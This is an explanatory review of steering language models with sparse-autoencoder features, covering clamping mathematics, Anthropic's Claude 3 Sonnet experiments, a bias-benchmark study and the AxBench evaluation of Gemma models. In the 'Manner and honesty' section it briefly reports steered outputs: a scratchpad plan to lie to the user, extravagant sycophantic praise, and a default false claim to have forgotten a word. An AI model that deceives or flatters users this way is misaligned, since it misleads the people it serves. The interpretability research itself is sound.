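# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features, from small open models to frontier models

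## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and how is a model steered with one?

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers. The model's layers revise this list, and the last one turns it into a prediction of the next token. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network trained to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit of the SAE is a feature, which has one of these directions and an activation on every token, usually zero. Many features are active on texts with a common subject, such as a city or a kind of programming error, and researchers label them accordingly. Steering with a feature means turning its contribution up or down while the model generates text, in the hope that the text changes as the label suggests.

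In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Other groups have since released SAEs for open models and used them to steer those models. Researchers still disagree about whether features become more specific and easier to control with scale, which can mean the size of the language model or of the SAE. Several of the published comparisons change both at once.

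### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the residual stream forms a direct path from the input layer to the output layer. A vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer therefore stays in the sum that all later layers receive, which is nearly all that steering relies on.

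Steering with a single added vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. An activation further along a direction contains more of that concept. Models also seem to represent far more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, which the superposition hypothesis explains by proposing that they use nearly perpendicular directions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but for a great many more that are nearly perpendicular. This causes some interference between concepts, which stays tolerable as long as only a few of them are present on any one token.

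Neither hypothesis is settled. Templeton and colleagues, whose whole method depends on both, call them a useful theory that "still isn't that tested", and think it plausible that some features are higher-dimensional shapes rather than single directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues that found such cases. Their interventions showed that the model computes with a whole subspace rather than any single direction in it. Steering along one direction would move the model through only part of such a concept.

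### The autoencoder

Write x for the residual vector at one token. The encoder of an SAE computes an activation for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder builds an approximation of x out of the features that are active:

x̂ = b₀ + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the one that matters for steering, and b₀ is a constant. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises this loss, averaged over many tokens:

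‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The sum on the right, weighted by λ, penalises activity, which pushes the network to explain each vector with few features. Each activation is multiplied by the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. With this factor, we can also treat each dᵢ as a direction of length one and count fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖ as the activation. The rest of this section follows that convention unless it mentions the length of a direction.

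SAEs differ mainly in the function that decides which features count as active. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive value. A TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and keeps a value, unaltered, only if it reaches that threshold. Google's Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs used in much of the open-model work, uses JumpReLU, and its training loss penalises the number of active features rather than their size. Penalising size is known to cause shrinkage, in which the SAE systematically underestimates the activations it keeps. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

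Dictionary width is the number of features in an SAE, and L0 is the average number of features active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser code. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and all three had an L0 below 300. In the widest one, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token. Width can overstate how many features an SAE uses. Over a sample of ten million tokens, 65% of the features in the widest SAE never became active, which left roughly 12 million in use, while in the narrowest about 2% never became active. Width also doesn't determine L0. Jørgensen and Hansen worked with Gemma Scope SAEs that had 131,000 features and an L0 of only about 10 or 11.

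Researchers label features afterwards, because the equations don't specify what a feature means. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to collect the texts on which a feature is active and ask a language model what they have in common.

### Clamping

Templeton and colleagues steered by clamping, which fixes one feature's activation at a chosen value α on every token, whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen give equations for the procedure, which runs as follows at each token.

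1. Encode: compute all the feature activations for x, decode them into x̂, and store the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
2. Overwrite: replace the activation f(x) of the chosen feature with α, and leave every other activation alone.
3. Decode: build a new reconstruction x̂′ from the edited activations.
4. Add back: pass x′ = x̂′ + e to the next layer in place of x.

It looks like a good deal of machinery, but most of it cancels. The decoder is a plain sum, and the edit touches one term of it, so the new reconstruction differs from the old one by the change in that term alone: x̂′ = x̂ + (α − f(x))·d. Adding e gives

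x′ = x̂ + (α − f(x))·d + (x − x̂) = x + (α − f(x))·d

Clamping thus adds a multiple of one decoder direction to the original vector. The SAE's other features and the quality of its reconstruction do not affect the result, and the encoder is needed only to compute f(x).

The cancellation depends on the last step, adding back the error term, which some descriptions skip. Hussein and colleagues put the edited reconstruction directly into the model, while *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the error term as an optional correction. Without it, the model receives x̂ + (α − f(x))·d, and the residual stream loses whatever the SAE failed to capture, even when the clamp changes nothing. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the error may have held up to 35% of it. An experiment that omits the error term measures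 the effect of the feature and the damage from the SAE together.

### Adding a fixed amount

Additive steering adds the same multiple c of the decoder direction d at each token, without using the encoder: x′ = x + c·d. It can use any direction, including a dense steering vector, which researchers compute without an SAE, usually as the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. Clamping instead adds d multiplied by α − f(x), which varies from token to token. When the feature is inactive, f(x) = 0, so clamping at α is the same as additive steering with c = α.

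Since features are inactive on nearly all tokens, the two methods mostly coincide when the aim is to push a concept into unrelated text. They come apart where the concept is already present. A clamp at half of a feature's maximum activation adds half the maximum on tokens where the feature is silent, and takes half the maximum away on tokens where it is at its peak. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) gives these flips of sign as its reason for using addition. Suppression shows a difference too. Clamping a feature to zero subtracts exactly what was there and does nothing elsewhere, whereas adding a negative multiple pushes every token away from the concept, including those that had nothing to do with it. (A clamp to a negative value, which Templeton and colleagues also used, does the same, even though the encoder itself never produces a negative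 activation.)

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared addition and clamping on Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used a score from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept, the relevance of the answer to the instruction, and fluency. Addition averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088, which is slightly odd, since one would expect the two methods to score about the same on an ordinary steering task. Clamping lowers activations that are already above the target, but this does not seem to cause the gap, because a variant that only raises activations scored 0.090. The paper also reports that very weak clamps affected the text much as very strong ones did.

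Their printed equations leave out the encoder's nonlinearity, which may explain the gap. Taken literally, the equations subtract a raw dot product where the true activation would be zero, so the clamp moves the vector by an arbitrary amount on tokens where the feature is inactive, even at strengths near zero. Until someone checks whether the code does the same, the gap is weak evidence that clamping itself is worse.

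### Units of strength

Steering strength is the size of the intervention. Studies report it in different units, which cannot be converted into one another without further information. For example, suppose a feature has a decoder direction of length 1 and a maximum activation of 8, and the residual vector at some token has length 50. One experimenter might clamp the feature at 10 times its maximum, which is 80, while another might add the direction at half the length of the residual vector, which is 25.

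| Invented example | Clamp at 10 × maximum | Addition of half the length |
|---|---|---|
| Strength as quoted | 10 | 0.5 |
| Amount added where the feature is inactive | 80 | 25 |
| Amount added where the feature is at its maximum | 72 | 25 |
| The same, feature inactive, in multiples of the maximum | 10 | 3.1 |
| The same, feature inactive, as a fraction of the vector's length | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The quoted numbers differ by a factor of 20, but the interventions differ by a factor of only about 3. If the feature's direction is perpendicular to the original vector, the clamp rotates the vector by 58 degrees and the addition rotates it by 27. For a feature with a maximum activation of 2 instead of 8, the clamp at "10" adds only 20, which makes it weaker than the addition. At high strengths, clamping is nearly the same as adding a fixed amount, because the amount it adds in this example varies only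 between 72 and 80 across all texts.

Published studies use all of these units. Templeton and colleagues give steering strengths as multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data, and typically tried values between −10 and 10. Wu and colleagues also multiply a factor by the maximum, but take the maximum from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. When they recomputed it on their own evaluation texts, the scores hardly changed. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to raw activations from 100 to 575 and choose the best value for each feature separately. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds 5 times the decoder vector throughout. If an SAE does not hold its directions to length one, the displacement also depends on their length, so *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses the length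 to convert multiples of the maximum into an actual displacement.

Raw steering strengths are not directly comparable between models because the length of the residual vector varies widely. At the layers they steered, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. They scaled their interventions to match, with additions of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. An addition of 400 is about half the average length in Gemma but would be more than eleven times that in Llama. The lengths do not follow model size, since Llama is the largest of the three models and has by far the shortest vectors. Length also varies within a model. Qwen's average over the tokens of its own answers was about 840, so an addition of 1,000 is about two thirds of the average length on the prompt but exceeds the average during the answer.

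*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the steering strength as a fraction of the length of each steered token's activation vector. The method builds dense steering vectors, but this unit works equally well for decoder directions and is probably the best one for comparing models. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which steers an image model, rescales each activation vector to its original length after steering, so that steering changes only its direction.

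Steering vectors of the same length can still have different effects, because their position and direction also matter. Papers differ in where they add the vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add it at every token of the prompt and the answer, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* only at the tokens the model generates, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction* only at the final token. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also distorted Qwen's residual stream in different directions by nearly the same amount. Suppressing three features together produced recipes and instructions filled with meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 answers, while distortions in random directions did so in 6 of 2,400.

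### Model size and dictionary width

Model size is the number of parameters in the language model. Dictionary width is the number of features in the SAE, which researchers choose after the model exists. Templeton and colleagues trained narrow and wide SAEs on the same model, so any difference between their features comes from the width and training of the SAEs, not from the model. A wider dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. If one instead keeps the width constant and moves to a larger model, that model may contain concepts that the dictionary has no room for, or its later layers may process an added vector differently.

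In practice the variables tend to change together. In the experiment of Wu and colleagues, clamping scored about 0.06 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.12 on the 9-billion one, and they note a marked improvement with scale. But the smaller model's SAEs had about 16,000 features and the larger model's about 131,000. The smaller model's SAEs also came from its base version, before instruction training, while the larger model's did not. Any of these three changes could explain the doubling. Additive steering with the same models and SAEs stayed level at 0.16 to 0.17, which is a reason not to read much into the rise. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's three models also differ in both size and number of SAE features (1.7 billion parameters with 32,000 features, 2 billion with 16,000, and 8 billion with 65,000), so their results show that a phenomenon recurs across models but cannot show how it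 scales.

### Specificity and controllability

Specificity is how reliably the labelled concept is present when the feature is active. Controllability is how reliably steering the feature produces the intended change while the text stays coherent. Templeton and colleagues tested the two separately. For specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature matched the proposed label. For the four features they examined most closely, which they had chosen for being easy to interpret, nearly all of the strongest activations matched, and weaker activations matched less well. A perfectly specific feature can still be inactive for most instances of its concept. They had less success measuring this converse property, sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present.

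Specificity and controllability might diverge because a feature's activation depends on its encoder weights w, while steering uses a different vector, its decoder direction d. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating, and caution against expecting the encoder's weights to represent a concept cleanly.

Wu and colleagues found that choosing SAE features that detected concepts much better did not improve steering. Features chosen by their published labels had an average detection score of 0.695, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score reflects both sensitivity and specificity. When they instead used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the average detection score rose to 0.917, while the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. These averages combine both models and both dictionary widths, so they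 don't show the effect of scale.

### What an intervention tests

A label drawn from activating examples describes a correlation between the feature and a concept in those texts. The feature might still have no effect on what the model writes next, as Templeton and colleagues point out. On two prompts, they compared how strongly each feature was active with how much the output changed when they removed it, and found a correlation of only 0.12. The examples also depend on the dataset they come from. Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Jørgensen and Hansen, found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset researchers used to look for it.

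Steering breaks the correlation because the experimenter, rather than the text, sets the feature's contribution. If the prompt is about tyres and the model starts to write about bridges, the added direction is the only available cause. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* shows how far evidence from activations can diverge from evidence from steering. It ranks features by a coefficient estimated from activations, then steers with the top-ranked ones. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the steering effects, and the two had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of task-and-feature pairs. The coefficients were re-estimated on data that played no part in choosing the features, so the gap is not just a result of picking extreme estimates.

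An intervention can also show that a feature's label is only partly right. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled one feature in Gemma-2-2B as a disclaimer about being an AI because its top activating examples contained such disclaimers. Pushing the model away from the feature's direction at moderate strength cut the disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%. It also put all of the answers into a collective "we" voice, which only 6% had used before. The text remained fluent. The activating examples gave no sign of this second effect, and a single test at one strength could have missed it.

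Steering, however, tests a feature under unusual conditions. Templeton and colleagues found that they generally had to clamp features beyond the maximum value seen in the training data to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features at once, and a clamp changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. A successful clamp at 10 times the maximum therefore shows that the direction can produce the concept, but not how much the feature contributes at the strengths that occur in ordinary text. A failed clamp is harder to interpret, because the label or the strength may be wrong, or the feature may detect its concept accurately but have little influence on the output.

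## What did clamping single features do to Claude 3 Sonnet?

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model, in March 2024 and published steering experiments on it that May and October. Newer Sonnet models have since replaced it, and Anthropic retired it on 21 July 2025, according to the company's *Model deprecations*.

Anthropic did not disclose Claude 3 Sonnet's parameter count. Templeton and colleagues say only that the model was much larger than those in most earlier steering work, so we can't learn from their experiments how steering changes with model size. Some of the steered features came from the SAE with about 1 million features and others from the one with 34 million, but the team did not steer the same concept with both, so we can learn little about the effect of dictionary width either.

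### The specificity test

Templeton and colleagues tested specificity most thoroughly on four features. Those labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" and "brain sciences" came from the widest SAE, and those labeled "transit infrastructure" and "monuments and popular tourist attractions" came from the narrowest.

Claude 3 Opus used a written rubric to grade how closely each of roughly 1,000 activating texts per feature related to the feature's label, and the team checked a number of the grades by hand. They then plotted the grades against activation strength. The plot matters because researchers usually label a feature from its few strongest examples, which can all fit the label even when most of the others don't.

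Weaker activations received lower grades, though many were still related to the label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. The transit feature, which covers trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline. The strength of an activation may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a feature may be most active on central examples of its concept and less active on related ones. The SAE may also separate concepts imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in weak activations. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. They were not very concerned about the decline because the largest activations have the most influence on the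 model's behaviour. They had also found that setting the weakest activations to zero could improve specificity without substantially increasing reconstruction error.

Besides these four hand-picked features, the team tested randomly chosen ones, but only against the model's individual neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on texts it hadn't seen. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons, and a separate comparison using the rubric found them more specific too. This gives some support for specificity beyond the hand-picked features, but nobody ran a similar test for steering.

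### The bridge and transit features

In the best-known experiment, the team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum activation. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, when asked "what is your physical form?", the model normally replied that it had none. With the feature clamped, it answered that it was "the iconic bridge itself", as VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* reported. Clamping the transit feature at 5 times its maximum had a milder effect, leading the model to mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

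Templeton and colleagues labelled both features using only texts on which they were active, then steered with them in prompts where they were inactive. Steering still had the effects one would predict from the labels. The directions evidently also worked in conversations between a user and an assistant, the format of most of the steering prompts, although the SAE's training data contained no such conversations.

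However, the bridge experiment supports a fairly loose version of the label. A feature that represents the bridge might be expected to make the model talk about the bridge, but it is less obvious why it should make the model identify as one. Probably the bridge was the only prominent subject the steered model could use to answer a question about its own form, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

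### Errors in code

Before steering with a code-error feature from the narrowest SAE, the team tried to rule out simpler labels for it. The feature was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it isn't a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, writing to a null pointer and calling a function with invalid input, so it isn't limited to typos in code. The team concluded that it represents a broad variety of programming errors, and suspected that other features represent further kinds.

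The steering prompts imitated an interactive Python session in which a user defines a function that adds two numbers and calls it with 1 and 2.

- The team gave the model correct code and clamped the feature at 3 times its maximum. The model wrote an error message instead of the answer. According to the invented message, Python could not add two integers.
- They then put the misspelled variable into the function and clamped the feature at −5 times its maximum. Without steering, the model correctly predicted an error about an undefined name. With steering, it gave the result that the code would have produced without the mistake.
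- They kept the faulty code and the negative clamp but added ">>>" to the end of the prompt, the sign that Python is ready for another line. The model now wrote the function out again with the spelling corrected.

A feature that simply made error messages more likely as the next piece of text could explain the first two results. Turning it up would produce a false error and turning it down would remove a real one, regardless of what the model had computed about the code. The rewritten function is harder to explain this way, because the model had to produce the correct spelling in the right place. That result is also the least robust of the three. Templeton and colleagues call it "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt, and they don't report how many variants they tried.

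### Addition

Another feature from the same SAE was active on the names of functions that add numbers. In one test, it was active on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" to add its inputs, but not when "bar" multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" called a different function that did the adding. The feature thus depends on what a function does, which the model has to work out from the surrounding code.

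Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature at 5 times its maximum activation while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The unsteered model answered 2 and explained the multiplication correctly. The steered model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

The explanation doesn't independently confirm that the clamp changed how the model read the function, because the steered model gave the number first. Once it had written 3, claiming that the function did addition was the easiest way to keep the rest of the answer consistent. Better evidence comes from the unclamped model. When it executed code that actually involved an addition function, this feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the output, so the model seems to use it for addition in ordinary operation as well.

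### Manner and honesty

Several other clamps changed the manner or honesty of the model's answers rather than their subject. All the features in this table came from the 1-million-feature SAE. Strengths are multiples of the maximum activation.

| Feature | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Extravagant praise for a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
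| Secrecy or discreetness | 5 | A plan, written in a scratchpad for reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Unsafe code | 5 | C code that overflows a buffer and fails to free memory |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2 | An admission that the model could not forget a word |
| Dialogue and assistants | −2 | More human-like answers, without the usual assistant persona |

The team asked the model to forget a word, which no transformer can do, and by default the model claimed to have forgotten it. Among the features active just before this reply, they found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped this feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information.

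They then got an accurate answer with a different feature, which they had labelled as openness and honesty. A successful clamp is therefore weaker evidence for a label than it looks. If features for conflict and for honesty both lead to the same confession, the confession can't tell us which concept a feature represents. (It might only show that the default answer was easy to dislodge. A control with unrelated features at the same strength would have helped here.)

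### Comparison with dense steering vectors

Templeton and colleagues compared features with dense steering vectors on seven concepts. They computed each dense vector from the one or two positive and negative examples they had used to find the feature, taking the middle-layer activations at the last token. If they had found the feature from positive examples alone, they wrote negative ones. They then adjusted the strength of each dense vector by hand, raising it when nothing changed and lowering it when the output became nonsense.

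The dense vectors worked about as well as the features did for gender bias and agreement, but only the features steered the model usefully for the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors.

The score of five wins and no losses overstates the advantage of SAE features. The team chose the seven concepts from cases where feature steering had already worked, so dense vectors could at best tie. The dense vectors were also built from as few as two texts, which leaves a lot of irrelevant detail in the difference between them, while the SAE had learned its directions from a very large dataset. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect that dense vectors might work as well or better with more examples, and they see the main value of features in revealing concepts that nobody had thought to specify beforehand.

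### Clamping to zero

Templeton and colleagues also clamped features to zero, one token position at a time, to measure how much each feature contributes at its natural strength.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured how far removing each feature shifted the model's preference for Sacramento, the right answer, over Albany. The five features with the largest effects were labeled "Kobe Bryant", "California", "Capitals", "Los Angeles" and "Los Angeles Lakers", which are the facts someone would need to work out the answer. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but removing the California or Los Angeles features made little difference.

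Most of the features with the largest effects on the output were not among the most active. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Attribution, a gradient-based estimate of a feature's effect that doesn't require removing the feature, identified eight of those ten. Someone who chooses a feature to steer with because it is strongly active on a prompt may therefore pick one that has little effect there.

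Templeton and colleagues concede that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the important features mainly reflected the input or the output rather than interesting steps in between. Still, in the cases that worked, the answer depended on several features at once, which fits their explanation of why steering with a single feature takes such strong clamps.

### Golden Gate Claude

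In the week the paper appeared, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, available for 24 hours on its chat site. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes some typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", according to his blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*.

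Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to pretend anything. It had not added a system prompt, which is extra text attached to every input, or trained the model further. The company called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That fairly describes the method, which moves the residual stream along a single direction. But the effect on the conversation was broad, since most replies mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant. If controllability means producing the intended change while the answer stays useful, the demonstration did well on the change but badly on usefulness, though that was part of its appeal. The announcement gives no steering strength and no measurements.

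The demonstration was easy to understand and inspired imitations, including dlouapre's *Eiffel Tower Llama*, in which a model constantly brings up the Eiffel Tower. It gave many people a flattering first impression of feature steering. Making a model turn every answer into a remark about a bridge takes only a strong push in one direction, while most practical uses would need a much smaller change that leaves the model's other behavior alone.

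### How the examples were chosen

The May 2024 paper doesn't report how often clamping a feature works. It names fewer than twenty features that the team steered with, out of millions. The team picked these by hand, some because their labels were especially clear and others because they were of interest for safety. The examples would look much the same whether clamping works for most features or for one in fifty. To estimate a success rate, the team would have had to clamp, say, a hundred random features and count how many changed the output as their labels predicted. Its only tests on randomly chosen features concerned their activations.

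The team could also choose the clamping strength. They found that the strength needed for interesting behaviour varied by feature, and the published strengths range from −5 to 20, with the highest used for a feature related to hatred and slurs. Each result comes from a search over settings, and the paper mostly shows one successful output per result. Such examples are acceptable evidence that a feature can have a certain effect, but a poor basis for estimating how reliably it does.

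No one measured the model's abilities under steering either, so we don't know whether Sonnet could still answer exam questions while a clamped feature made it describe itself as a bridge. Templeton and colleagues were trying to show that features have the causal effects their labels suggest, and they say that improving steering for its own sake was not their aim.

### A test with benchmarks

In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), a team at Anthropic measured some of what the demonstrations had left out. The team steered Sonnet with 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE, mostly related to social bias and politics, and ran every benchmark with every feature. The list in Durmus and colleagues (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, includes ageism, gender roles, racism, left-wing politics and impartiality, and a few less obvious choices such as Asian food. The team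 still chose the features by hand, but reported results for all of them.

They measured ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about opinions on abortion and immigration. They estimated accuracy by sampling ten answers to each question.

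The study cites the May paper for its steering method, so its "steering factor" is presumably also a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. It describes the intervention as adding a constant rather than clamping, but this makes little difference where the feature is inactive.

The team tried nine factors between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU was highest between −5 and 5, a range they call the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside it. To their surprise, the same range held for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA were similar. The edges of the range are approximate because the team tried so few values, and sampling noise could hide small losses inside it.

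The bridge feature was not among the 29. But if its range is similar to theirs, the clamp at 10 that made the model identify as a bridge was strong enough to damage the model's knowledge of other subjects. The clamps on code errors and addition, at 3 and ±5, would have been within that range or at its edge.

Durmus and colleagues asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model gave several completions, using both "he" and "she" for the nurse. At a steering factor of 5, it wrote "she" and added that nursing had historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it produced a rambling passage about the number of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

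### Biases other than the one named

Within the sweet spot, the features often changed the biases named in their labels, though not always in the expected direction. As the team raised the factor for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5, the score for gender bias rose by 10% rather than falling. (These percentages seem to be percentage points, since Anthropic describes a fall from 25% to near zero as a decrease of 25%.) The team suggests that the steered model put too much emphasis on gender, which the benchmark counted as bias. The label also describes only the topic of the texts on which the feature is active, so we can't tell from it whether strengthening the feature will increase or reduce bias in the answers.

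The same change raised the age bias score by 13%, slightly more than it raised the gender bias score. The feature isn't particularly active on texts about age, so looking at its activations would not have revealed this off-target effect.

The same problem was clearer in the political questions. The table shows the change in the share of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers, in percentage points. For features, this is the change as the steering factor rises. For prompts, which the team also tested, it is the gap between the lowest and highest results from five instructions. A dash means the study's text gives no number.

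| Intervention | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Feature: left-wing political ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Feature: political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Feature: immigration | – | +3.9 |
| Five prompts about abortion | 70 | 35 |
| Five prompts about immigration | 22 | 51 |

The anti-abortion feature had a large effect on answers about abortion, as its label predicted. It also moved the answers about immigration more than five times as far as the immigration feature did. The wording of the labels may explain part of this. The only immigration feature in the appendix has a rather narrow label, the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers. Someone could write about that idea at length to reject it, so the feature may represent a topic of debate, while the anti-abortion feature represents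 a position.

For comparison, the team wrote five prompts for each topic that assigned the model a view, from strongly supportive to strongly opposed. The abortion prompts moved the answers on immigration half as far as the answers on abortion, and the anti-abortion feature moved them 43% as far. So the spillover between these two topics does not seem to come mainly from the SAE. Views on abortion and immigration tend to go together in the text that models learn from, and a model that has learned this association will probably show it whether it is steered with prompts or features. Oddly, the prompt to oppose abortion strongly produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than the prompt to oppose it in general (83%).

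The weak effect of the immigration feature looks like a real failure of control, since prompts on the same topic moved the answers by 51 points. Anthropic concludes that prompting and feature steering had comparable sensitivity and specificity, but considers its comparison preliminary. Steering had no clear advantage in precision on these questions, although it works by a different mechanism and Anthropic had presented it as quite different from a prompt when announcing Golden Gate Claude.

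### Features that lowered bias broadly

The most encouraging results came from two features not tied to any particular group. Turning up "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Compared with no steering, setting the multiple-perspectives feature to a factor of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%.

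Steering with the neutrality feature slightly reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, while steering with the multiple-perspectives feature, the study's best, left it largely unchanged. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* summarises the study as finding less bias at the expense of performance. That is true of the neutrality feature and of high steering factors generally, but too strong for the multiple-perspectives feature.

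The effect of a separate feature for political neutrality is harder to interpret. Clamping it raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the team takes as a sign of neutrality. But if each question offers two sides, a model that picked at random would also reach 50%. The MMLU results make a general breakdown unlikely at these strengths, though the feature could still have made the model indifferent to this kind of question without making it more balanced. Free-form answers would help distinguish the two, but the study scored only multiple-choice answers.

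The team lists several other limitations. They steered the model on the user's question as well as on its own answer, which may have changed how it understood the question. They did not compare the features with dense steering vectors. They also kept the SAE's dictionary width fixed, although they thought a wider one might produce features with stronger effects on their own topics and fewer effects elsewhere.

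## How well do features steer open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters?

The Claude experiments showed that steering with a single feature can work, but not how often it does, and nobody outside Anthropic could repeat them. Anyone can download an open model and its SAEs and run the test. Much of this work uses Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues at Google released in 2024 for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The SAEs cover different layers and dictionary widths, some at several levels of sparsity. Neuronpedia publishes labels for many of the features, most of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, stops at 9 billion parameters because the labels for the 27-billion-parameter model were not public when they built it.

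### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench, published in January 2025, measures how well a method can work a given concept into a model's answers. Wu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the Neuronpedia labels, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

For each concept, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary requests from the public Alpaca-Eval collection and steered its answers at 14 strengths. GPT-4o mini gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it responded to the request, and how fluent it was. The researchers used five of the requests to choose the best strength for the concept and the other five to score the steering at that strength.

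The score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Jørgensen and Hansen later ran the same test and published some of the steered answers. While clamping a feature for alcohol, they asked Gemma-2-9B how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge rated this 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score, which is the harmonic mean of the ratings, is 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. While clamping a feature for China, they asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model described Beijing. It got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0, because the reciprocal of a rating grows without limit as the rating approaches zero.

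This is harsh, but with an ordinary average, an unsteered model that answers well and never mentions the concept would still score 1.33, from ratings of 0, 2 and 2.

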